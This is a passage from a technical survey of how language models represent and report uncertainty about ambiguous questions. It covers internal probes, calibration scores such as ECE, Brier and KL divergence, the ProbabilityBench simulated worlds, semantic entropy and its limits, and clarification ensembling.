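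The experiments used harder sources. One has three hidden states, A, B and C, and stays in the same state 90% of the time. At each step it prints a letter that matches its new state 85% of the time. After the letters "AB", the correct probabilities are about 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. The network saw only the letters during training. Shai and colleagues then found a linear formula that closely recovered the three probabilities for each possible input from the 64 numbers in the network's final hidden state. The fit became very poor when they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input.

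A second source prints two random digits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. The network's activity differed between situations with identical next-token distributions. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between the correct sets of probabilities, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token distributions. The information was spread over several layers and partly absent from the last one, so a probe on a single layer could have missed it.

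This network therefore represents the probability of each possibility, not just a general sign of uncertainty. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether it uses these probabilities to update its predictions. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states. Language has far too many for a network to give each one its own dimension, so a language model would have to store them in a compressed form, which nobody can yet compare with a correct answer.

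### Candidate words at the end of a line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how a full-sized model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhyming poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to occur with one concept. At the line break before the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the words in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". They found features of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

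Hanna and Ameisen use this result to set a stricter standard for planning. The internal representation of a word must cause the model both to write that word later and to write a context that leads up to it. Qwen-3 14B meets this standard in a simple case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help the model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom wrote a line that led up to it, so the finding about Claude doesn't hold for language models in general.

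Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes can be misleading. In large Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and replacing the hidden state there did change their rhymes. *What's the plan?* found that steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the internal activity, can change the rhyme in many models.

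Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" are both good endings for a line, and the user would accept either, as with the request for any film with a talking snake. The experiment shows that a model can have several candidates active at once and use them, but these candidates are words to write, not meanings the user may have intended.

### Where to look for uncertainty

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) orders the places where researchers can look for uncertainty. The components of each layer add their outputs to the hidden state. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, and grouping whole answers by meaning turns those into probabilities of meanings. Each step can lose information. For example, adding up the components' outputs hides what each one contributed, and grouping by meaning removes differences in wording.

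They illustrate this with a small Qwen model. On a mathematics question, its sampled answers all agreed on the same wrong result, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty, so looking only at the meanings of the answers would have missed that uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of the same view, so looking only at the tokens would have overstated the uncertainty.

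If a model's completions split between two readings, the activity that produced them must carry enough information to continue either one, so Aina and Linzen's completion counts are indirect evidence about the network's internal state. Completions that all follow one reading don't show that the other is absent inside the network, because the hidden state could still carry a trace of it. Finding that trace usually takes a probe, which may pick up information the model doesn't use.

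### Two readings or one flag

A model could represent ambiguity as a single number that is high for ambiguous questions and low for clear ones. Or it could represent a weight for each reading, such as 5/9 for the 1967 *Jungle Book* film and 4/9 for the 2016 one. The single number could be calculated from the weights, but not the other way around. A system with only the single number could tell the user that a question is unclear, but it would also need the readings themselves to ask "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?"

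Researchers can tell these apart with interventions. Raising a flag should make the model output a clarifying question, a hedge or a refusal, without favouring either actor. Strengthening the 1967 reading should make "Sterling Holloway" more probable and "Scarlett Johansson" less probable. It should also change the answer to a follow-up question about who voiced the bear. If it doesn't, the intervention may only have made one name more likely.

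By this standard, the neurons that Zhang and colleagues found are at most a flag. The completion counts and the third AmbiEnt test distinguish individual readings, but only through the probabilities of the text that follows. Shai and colleagues found separate weights inside a network but didn't intervene on them. The Anthropic researchers did intervene on separate candidates, but these weren't readings of a request.

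Researchers could combine these methods using the sentences from Aina and Linzen. They would fit a separate probe for each analysis of "The employees understood the contract" and check whether each probe's output matches the share of completions that follow its analysis. Then they would strengthen, inside the network, the analysis in which the contract is the subject of a new clause. If the model holds both readings, more completions should follow that analysis and remain grammatical. If the completions only became vaguer, or the model began to ask what the sentence meant, the researchers would have found only a flag for ambiguity.

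## Whether a model's probabilities match real odds

A model that gives the 1967 film a weight of 5/9 and the 2016 film 4/9 helps its user only if those weights are roughly right, and what counts as right depends on the prompt. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent*, distinguish three probabilities that a model could give to "heads". If the model is continuing a written report of a toss, its probability for "heads" should match how often such reports contain the word, which might be 70% if people prefer to write about heads. If the user asks for the odds, the model should write "60%". If the user asks for a prediction, the model should always answer "heads", because that is right 60% of the time, while answering "heads" in 60% of replies would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

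The probability a model should give a word depends on whether it is continuing a text or answering a question about it. Suppose "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" 70% of the time. A model continuing that phrase should give "are" a probability of 0.7. If a user instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should give "are" a probability close to 1, because "are" is the correct answer.

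The probability a model assigns to a reply is a poor measure of its confidence that the reply is correct. If a user asks when the economist Mark Bils was born, a model that aims for accuracy should always give its best date, even if that date has only a 30% chance of being correct. It can express its doubt by adding "but I'm not sure". How often a claim appears in text can also differ from how often it is true. Wagner and Abend cite research in which models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

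Models can also make a prediction when the user wants a random draw. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" in all ten trials, giving it an average probability of at least 0.998. Both also answered 4 on every die roll. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 a probability of 0.96, and still gave it 0.92 when told that the die was fair.

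### Three ways to score a probability

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are correct, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.2. If it gives ten more at 60% confidence and six are correct, the gap is 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

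Small tests inflate ECE. A forecaster who correctly gives each of ten fair coin tosses a 50% chance of heads will have an average ECE of about 0.12, because ten tosses seldom produce exactly five heads. Researchers also group predictions differently, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better.

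If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, each correct answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so seven correct and three wrong answers average 0.25. At 70% confidence, the same ten answers average 0.21.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting q gives an expected score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0.7. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also a proper scoring rule. Pretraining minimizes this loss for the next token.

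Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares a reported probability q with the true probability p:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is 0.86, a report of 0.8 scores 0.012 nats.
A report of 0.5 scores 0.288 nats.

KL divergence is the part of the expected log loss that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have avoided. It is the most direct of these measures, but calculating it requires those probabilities, and for real events we observe only the outcomes.

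ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, and a useless forecaster can get a perfect score. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, and a forecaster gives every paper a 25% chance. A quarter of those papers get in, so the ECE is zero, yet the forecasts don't help anyone tell a strong paper from a weak one. The Brier score and AUROC do show the problem. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.19, whereas someone who knew every decision would get zero. The AUROC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model trained only to reduce ECE. The model moved towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

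### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the options had letters, so that a single token gave the answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "True" helped separate correct answers from wrong ones, especially if it first saw several of its other attempts. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly do it for arithmetic and code, but their estimates there were poorly calibrated.

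Most of these tests used models without post-training. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained on human feedback. These models' probabilities looked miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of the error. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as further evidence that such training can harm calibration.

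Tian and colleagues then asked post-trained models to state their confidence as a number, and compared that number with the share of ten sampled replies that gave the most common answer. The table shows the ECE for GPT-4 on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
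| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated with one answer | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated with four possible answers | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stating several possible answers helped most where GPT-4 was badly overconfident, but stated confidence wasn't always better than confidence estimated by counting samples. On SciQ, the first version of Claude had a worse ECE when it stated a confidence with one answer (0.265) than when the researchers counted samples (0.216). On TriviaQA, GPT-4's sampled confidence had a slightly better Brier score (0.077) than its stated confidence (0.084) after both were rescaled. There, asking GPT-4 for a number brought its overall confidence closer to its actual accuracy but didn't better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

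Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain much of the difference between the two kinds of model in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Nearly all the models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size and whether they answered in a word or a full sentence.

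Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration using the example of a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples give the same answer. Lowering the probability of that answer on those questions would reduce the model's log loss, so pretraining should already have made that correction. The correction requires the model to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, but not which answer is correct. When they trained small add-ons to predict these distributions, the models whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

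This mechanism fails when a model can't predict its answer before reasoning through the problem. On school mathematics problems, models without post-training became underconfident when they reasoned in writing. The most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in too few of the samples. Training that rewards preferred replies can also make a model miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the version trained only to imitate good replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training did not.

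Wagner and Abend's distinction helps explain both results. People who write down the answer to a trivia question usually know it, so text frequencies match the truth fairly well. Reward training favours the best reply over reproducing those frequencies, and Wagner and Abend argue that the resulting loss of calibration is neither surprising nor a defect. Their argument is reasonable for the reply itself, but the loss leaves the user without a useful measure of confidence unless the model also states one. Further training can reverse the loss. In *Restoring Calibration*, training that targeted calibration reduced one preference-trained model's ECE from 0.195 to 0.024.

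### Models that return only probabilities

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options and writes no text. Several other companies now offer similar models. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Jev had an ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.056 for the confidence stated by Claude Haiku, 0.075 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.087 for Claude Opus. But another decision model, Clef, did worse than all of these at 0.132. Kev-4B, a small decision model, roughly matched Haiku's ECE but had a higher Brier score because it was less accurate.

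These probabilities can also depend on wording. *TypedBench* (2026) cites an independent test in which rephrasing a question changed accuracy by 33 percentage points. It cites another in which the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was about four times what chance alone would produce in a sample of that size.

### ProbabilityBench, where the true odds are known

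All of these tests compare probabilities with single outcomes. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead built three simulated worlds where they could calculate the true probability for every text. The worlds cover peer review, company defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret.

In the peer-review world, each paper has eight qualities, such as novelty, validity and clarity, at level 0, 1 or 2. A weighted sum of the levels, with small bonuses for certain combinations, gives the paper's score. The simulation adds a random whole number from −5 to 5, which is zero 72% of the time, and accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious flaw. A template then turns the qualities into a short memo that never mentions the random number. The true probability follows from adding up the possible hidden states:

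P(accept | memo) = P(states that fit the memo and lead to acceptance) / P(all states that fit the memo)

One memo describes a theoretical paper with sound arguments, strong evidence and clear writing, but little novelty and a narrow topic. The paper's score is 12.0, so it is accepted whenever the random number is zero or higher. Zero has a probability of 0.72 and the positive numbers have a combined probability of 0.14, so the chance of acceptance is exactly 0.86.

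In a harder setting, the memo leaves out novelty. The three levels of novelty have probabilities of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25, and this paper's chances of acceptance at those levels are 86%, 98% and 99.5%. The weighted average is 0.93, which is the true probability of acceptance given the shorter memo. Even a forecaster who knew all the rules would be wrong about 9.1% of the papers in this setting.

Dai and colleagues used the harder setting to compare eight decision models with eight generative ones, which write their probability as text. The models didn't see the rules, but they got 25 example memos with their outcomes, then estimated probabilities for 900 new cases in each world. A generative model was the most accurate in all three worlds. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two.

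The decision models offered better value. Terra costs $2 per million tokens of input and $12 per million of output, while Jev costs about four cents per million of input and nothing for output. Across the three worlds, Dai and colleagues found fourteen cases where no rival beat a model on both price and accuracy, ten of which involved decision models. The eight generative models didn't include GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus, so the comparison doesn't show how those larger models would do.

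A further test varied the number of examples. In peer review, Jev's KL divergence fell from 0.248 nats with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper generative model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. A forecaster who ignored the memos and always reported the world's overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, would score about 0.36 nats, which is better than Luna's score with 50 examples. (The 0.36 is the entropy of the outcome, 0.55 nats, minus the 0.19 that remains even with perfect use of the memo.) Luna's results varied widely between worlds and repetitions. In credit risk, the examples helped both models.

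A good score here shows that a model can work out odds from descriptions and examples. Nothing in these worlds depends on remembered facts, so the score doesn't measure whether the model's confidence in a remembered birthday is right. The memos also use fixed phrases, unlike most of what people write to a chatbot.

### The curse of ambiguity

ProbabilityBench covers yes-or-no outcomes, but a next-token distribution may have to cover thousands of possible words. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that distributions become harder to learn as they spread over more tokens. They call this spread "ambiguity", whether or not the text has several readings. They measure it as the effective number of options, e^H, where H is the entropy in nats. The imaginary answers about the snake have an entropy of 0.94 nats, or about 2.6 effective options.

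They find four causes in a simplified model where k tokens are equally likely to come next. First, storing this distribution takes about k times as much of the network's capacity as storing a single continuation. Second, the final hidden state needs up to 2k numbers to represent every possible set of k tokens exactly. Third, learning starts more slowly because each of the k tokens appears in only 1/k of the examples. Fourth, each training example shows one sampled token instead of the whole distribution, which adds noise proportional to (k − 1)/k.

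Zucchet and colleagues compared a small transformer's probabilities with the true ones by training it on artificial text with known word frequencies. Among contexts that were equally common in training, those with more possible continuations had larger errors. The network gave too much probability to words that never followed. Nobody knows the true distribution for natural text, so when they tested OLMo-2 1B, they used the probabilities of its 13-billion-parameter relative in place of the true ones. The smaller model again deviated more where the larger one's probabilities were more spread out. This is weaker evidence, because the larger model only approximates the true distribution. Zucchet and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in larger models but not to disappear.

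For a request with two readings, most of these problems are small. Two equally likely tokens require at most four numbers in the hidden state, which often has thousands. Sampling noise is the exception because it already reaches half its maximum when k is 2. The curse should matter much more for the first line of a story than for a choice between two films.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

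Good calibration doesn't ensure that a model will decline to answer when it should. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 medical exam questions. Jev was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 against GPT-6 Sol's 0.146. For 162 of the questions, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose it for 10.5% of them and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%.

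Jev's better calibration didn't help with deciding which answers to trust either. Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 on 52.9% of the exam questions, and 93.4% of those answers were correct. But GPT-6 Sol's most confident answers, covering a similar share of the questions, were just as accurate. On a separate set of difficult diagnoses, Jev's probabilities were worse than GPT-6 Sol's at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.645 against 0.768).

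Even if the model correctly chose "I don't know or cannot answer", the user would be unsure what to do next, because the option covers both a gap in the model's knowledge and a question that nobody could answer as written.

### What a correct 50/50 leaves out

Calibration tests have the same limitation. A model might answer questions like the one about the snake and questions about obscure birthdays with 50% confidence, and match the answer key on half of each. Its ECE would then be zero, although only the first kind of question calls for asking the user to clarify.

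Knowing the true probability doesn't solve this. In the peer-review world, take a theoretical paper with a broad topic and sound arguments but poor writing, and give it middling evidence, comparisons, robustness and reproducibility. If the memo leaves out novelty, the rules give it almost exactly a 50% chance:

| Novelty | Probability of this level | Score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
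| Incremental | 0.48 | 10.4 | 5% |
| Substantial | 0.27 | 12.1 | 86% |
| Major | 0.25 | 13.8 | 98% |
| Not stated | – | – | 50% |

A model that assigns 50% has a KL divergence of almost zero. It may have learned how the conference decides and can identify one question, about the paper's novelty, that would resolve most of the uncertainty. Or it may have assigned 50% because it learned nothing about how the conference decides, so an answer about novelty wouldn't improve its forecast. It would get the same score for giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, where neither a question to the user nor more training could improve the forecast.

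## Semantic entropy and its failure on ambiguous questions

Calibration tests compare a model's probabilities with known outcomes. A user with a new question usually has no correct answer to compare against, but can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that has learned the capital of France keeps naming Paris, while one that is guessing a birthday tends to give a different date each time. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turned this check into a number called semantic entropy, which is calculated by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups.

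### Ten answers to one question

The method starts by sampling about ten answers. Next, a language model that can judge inferences compares them. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Sterling Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" belong together. The last step computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers. Ten answers to the question about the snake in the *Jungle Book* might look like this:

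| Group | Sampled wordings | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway | "Sterling Holloway" (three times), "It was Sterling Holloway", "Holloway did" | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| Johansson | "Scarlett Johansson" (twice), "It was Scarlett Johansson", "Johansson did" | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Third name | One wrong name | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The last column adds up to 0.94 nats. Treating the seven wordings as separate outcomes would give 1.83 nats, but the extra 0.89 is only uncertainty about phrasing.

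Kuhn and colleagues used the probability the model gave to each sampled text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented a later version of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and found that counting the answers, as in the table, works about as well. The method can therefore be used with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

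The grouping can be too strict. "Sterling Holloway, in the 1967 film" entails "Sterling Holloway", but the shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one, so the two may end up in separate groups. If two of the five Holloway answers named the film and were grouped separately from the other three, the entropy would rise to 1.28 nats, even though those two would be the most helpful of the ten. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar mistake. They asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

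### How well it finds wrong answers

Researchers judge such a score by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher entropy than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers with entropies of 1.3, 0.9 and 0, and two correct answers with entropies of 0.3 and 0. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in four and the lower entropy in one, and the remaining pair is tied. The AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

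Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models without post-training. For the largest they tested, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was correct.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer. To adapt the method to biographies written by GPT-4, they split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

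Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on may correctly answer KRAS G12C in one sample and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D in the next.

### Why spread signals error when one answer is right

Semantic entropy measures only how spread out a model's answers are, so it isn't obvious that it should detect errors at all. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why it does and when it stops working. They compare the model's distribution over groups of answers, p, with the true distribution, p*:

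total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the true answer distribution p*, and the KL divergence KL(p*‖p) measures how far the model's distribution p is from p*. A useful warning should track the KL divergence rather than H(p*).

If a question has one correct answer, high model entropy guarantees a gap. p* gives that answer a probability of 1, so H(p*) is zero and the gap is −ln p(correct answer). If there are three possible answers and the model's entropy is 0.94 nats, no answer can have a probability above about 0.61, so the gap is at least about 0.5 nats.

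Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can give nearly all its probability to a wrong one. But confident mistakes produce a large loss. If a model gives a wrong answer at least 95% probability, the correct one has at most 5%, and the loss on that question is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats. Suppose 80% of the model's answers are this confident and its average loss over all questions is 0.3 nats. Then at most 0.3/(0.8 × 3), or 12.5%, of its confident answers can be wrong. For a model that does well on average, low entropy therefore usually indicates a correct answer.

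The same reasoning covers ensembles, which put the question to several models. Their usual score is mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the individual models

The mutual information between the answer and the choice of model in an ensemble is high when each model is confident in its answer but the models disagree. It can't exceed the entropy of the models' averaged distribution, so when it is high, that entropy is high too. If the question has only one correct answer, the averaged distribution must then differ from the true distribution, which puts all its probability on that answer.

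### Why the inference breaks when the truth is spread

The guarantee no longer holds once several answers can be correct. The model that gives the three names probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a semantic entropy of 0.94 nats, whatever the true distribution is. If the true distribution matches the model's, the gap is zero. If the third name is the only correct answer, the gap is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats.

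Tomov and colleagues prove that this works for any distribution over K answers. The true distribution could match the model's exactly, or it could put all its probability on the model's least probable answer, in which case the gap between the two distributions is at least ln K. No formula that uses only the model's answer probabilities can distinguish these cases.

Low entropy also becomes unreliable. Suppose the true shares are 5/9 for Holloway and 4/9 for Johansson. A model that has barely learned about the 2016 film might give Holloway a probability of 0.98 and each of the other names 0.01. Its entropy is only 0.11 nats, but its gap is 1.37 nats.

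Suppose an ensemble has two models, one that always answers "Holloway" and one that always answers "Johansson". Their mutual information is ln 2, the maximum for two models. If the truth is an even split, the average of the two models matches it exactly and the gap is zero. Mutual information can therefore be high even when the average is right. The disagreement would still be a fair warning about either model, because each misses half of the truth and a user normally talks to only one.

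The proof also doesn't establish how often such cases occur, which has to be measured. Entropy could still be a decent guide in practice if models usually spread probability across answers because they lacked knowledge.

### Counting answers in Wikipedia

To measure the gap, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They started from AmbigQA, which includes many ambiguous questions, and MAQA, whose questions have several correct answers. They reworded each question to ask for exactly one answer and used a language model to pick out a keyword. Then they searched 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for ones containing both the keyword and an accepted answer. They used another model to check whether each passage stated the fact, since a passage that mentions Apple and Steve Jobs may be about him running the company rather than founding it.

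The relative counts served as the true distribution. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", there were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting collections, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without post-training. Because the gap is a number rather than a right-or-wrong label, they used a version of AUROC that measures how often the question with the higher score also has the larger gap. Random guessing still scores 0.5. The table gives the range of results across models.

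| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Probe on the hidden state (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

The fall was larger on MAQA*, where the true answers are more spread out, and it grew with model size. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. A small model's answers are spread out mostly because it hasn't learned the correct one, whereas a large model may have learned several correct answers.

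On the questions whose true answers were most spread out, the relationship reversed. Higher entropy went with a smaller gap, because a model that concentrated on one answer had missed the others. Interpreting the score correctly therefore requires already knowing how many good answers the question has.

These results depend on a debatable definition of error. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and splits the rest between fuel and oxygen always names a correct part of the fire triangle, yet its error, measured as the gap from the Wikipedia counts, is about 1.9 nats. As Wagner and Abend argued about calibration, an assistant's answers needn't match the frequencies in text. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach these counts even with unlimited data, although counts from two other text collections gave similar results.

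The fire-triangle question also needs no clarification. It has three good answers, much as several films would satisfy the request for any film with a talking snake. Tomov and colleagues deliberately exclude ambiguity that a user could resolve, but their proof still applies to the snake question because it does not depend on why the true distribution is spread across several answers.

### When any accepted answer counts as correct

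Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, used a more practical standard, marking an answer as correct if it matched any accepted one. For Qwen3-14B on the original AmbigQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 on unambiguous questions and 0.68 on ambiguous ones, still above the 0.5 expected by chance. The different standard probably explains much of why the score fell less here than on MAQA* and AmbigQA*. If either actor counts as correct, the only errors left are names that fit neither film, and a model that produces those is more likely to be guessing.

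One of their examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of a wrong answer. When they added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance dropped to almost zero.

Across all of AmbigQA, this addition raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513. The ratio measures how well a score identifies answers to withhold, where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect. Human labels of ambiguity, used in place of the estimates, raised it only to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The estimate may also reflect something else, such as how hard the question is, in which case not all of the gain comes from recognising ambiguity.

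Neither standard quite suits a user who asks about the snake with one film in mind. Scoring against the Wikipedia counts penalises a model for favouring one film, even if it is the film the user means. Accepting any answer gives full marks for "Scarlett Johansson" even when the user has just watched the 1967 film. For that user, an entropy of 0.94 is a reasonable warning that the reply may be about the wrong film.

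### Errors that every sample repeats

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. They argue that semantic entropy measures how tightly a model's answers cluster, which shows whether the answers are consistent but not whether they are true. If all ten samples give the same wrong birthday, the entropy is zero, just as it is for ten correct answers. They extend the criticism to scores based on the similarity between answers and to P(True).

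They also object that the scores depend on arbitrary settings. At a temperature near zero, for example, all samples agree, so the entropy is always zero. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two question collections, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The low figures follow almost from the definition, since self-consistent errors all have an entropy near zero. The result on model size is more informative. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend holds, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of errors as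 models get larger.

The best reply is that Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, not to test whether answers are true. They wrote that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They think a misconception learned from the training data has a different cause from a guess and needs a different remedy. Semantic entropy also did better overall than methods that can detect both arbitrary and systematic errors, so arbitrary errors are common enough to be worth catching.

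Chen and colleagues anticipate the related objection that an uncertainty score should measure a model's belief, not the truth. They answer that a score is no safeguard if it indicates confidence in a false answer, and that researchers themselves test these scores against correct answers. This is a good argument against treating low entropy as proof that an answer is right, but it doesn't show that the method fails at its narrower task.

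Their case against P(True) is weaker because it rests on a plot in which the model's hidden states for answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters, which could happen with almost any score computed from those states. In tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, while probes trained on correct and incorrect answers from the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86. The network can therefore contain information about an error even when its sampled answers all agree. Chen and colleagues also recommend this kind of training on known answers.

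A second model can also help detect errors that the first model repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But two models can disagree about an ambiguous question without either being wrong, for example if one always names Holloway and the other always names Johansson.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's own answers, not their truth, which is an advantage for finding out which answers the model treats as possible. The groups are more useful here than the entropy of 0.94, because they identify the alternatives (five answers of "Holloway" and four of "Johansson"). But the method finds only alternatives that the model actually samples. In the tests by Tomov and colleagues, the entropy of post-trained models was zero for most questions, even when several answers were correct. If a chatbot answers "Sterling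 Holloway" ten times out of ten, semantic entropy won't reveal that the question could refer to a second film, just as it wouldn't reveal a repeated error.

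## Telling an unclear question from a missing fact

Rewording can separate the snake question from the birthday question, which semantic entropy can't do. Adding a year to the snake question settles who voiced the snake, but no rewording helps a model that never learned the birthday. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures this difference. One language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each version several times. A formula then separates disagreement between the versions from uncertainty within each one.

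### Splitting the entropy

H(answer) = I(answer; version) + average H(answer | version)

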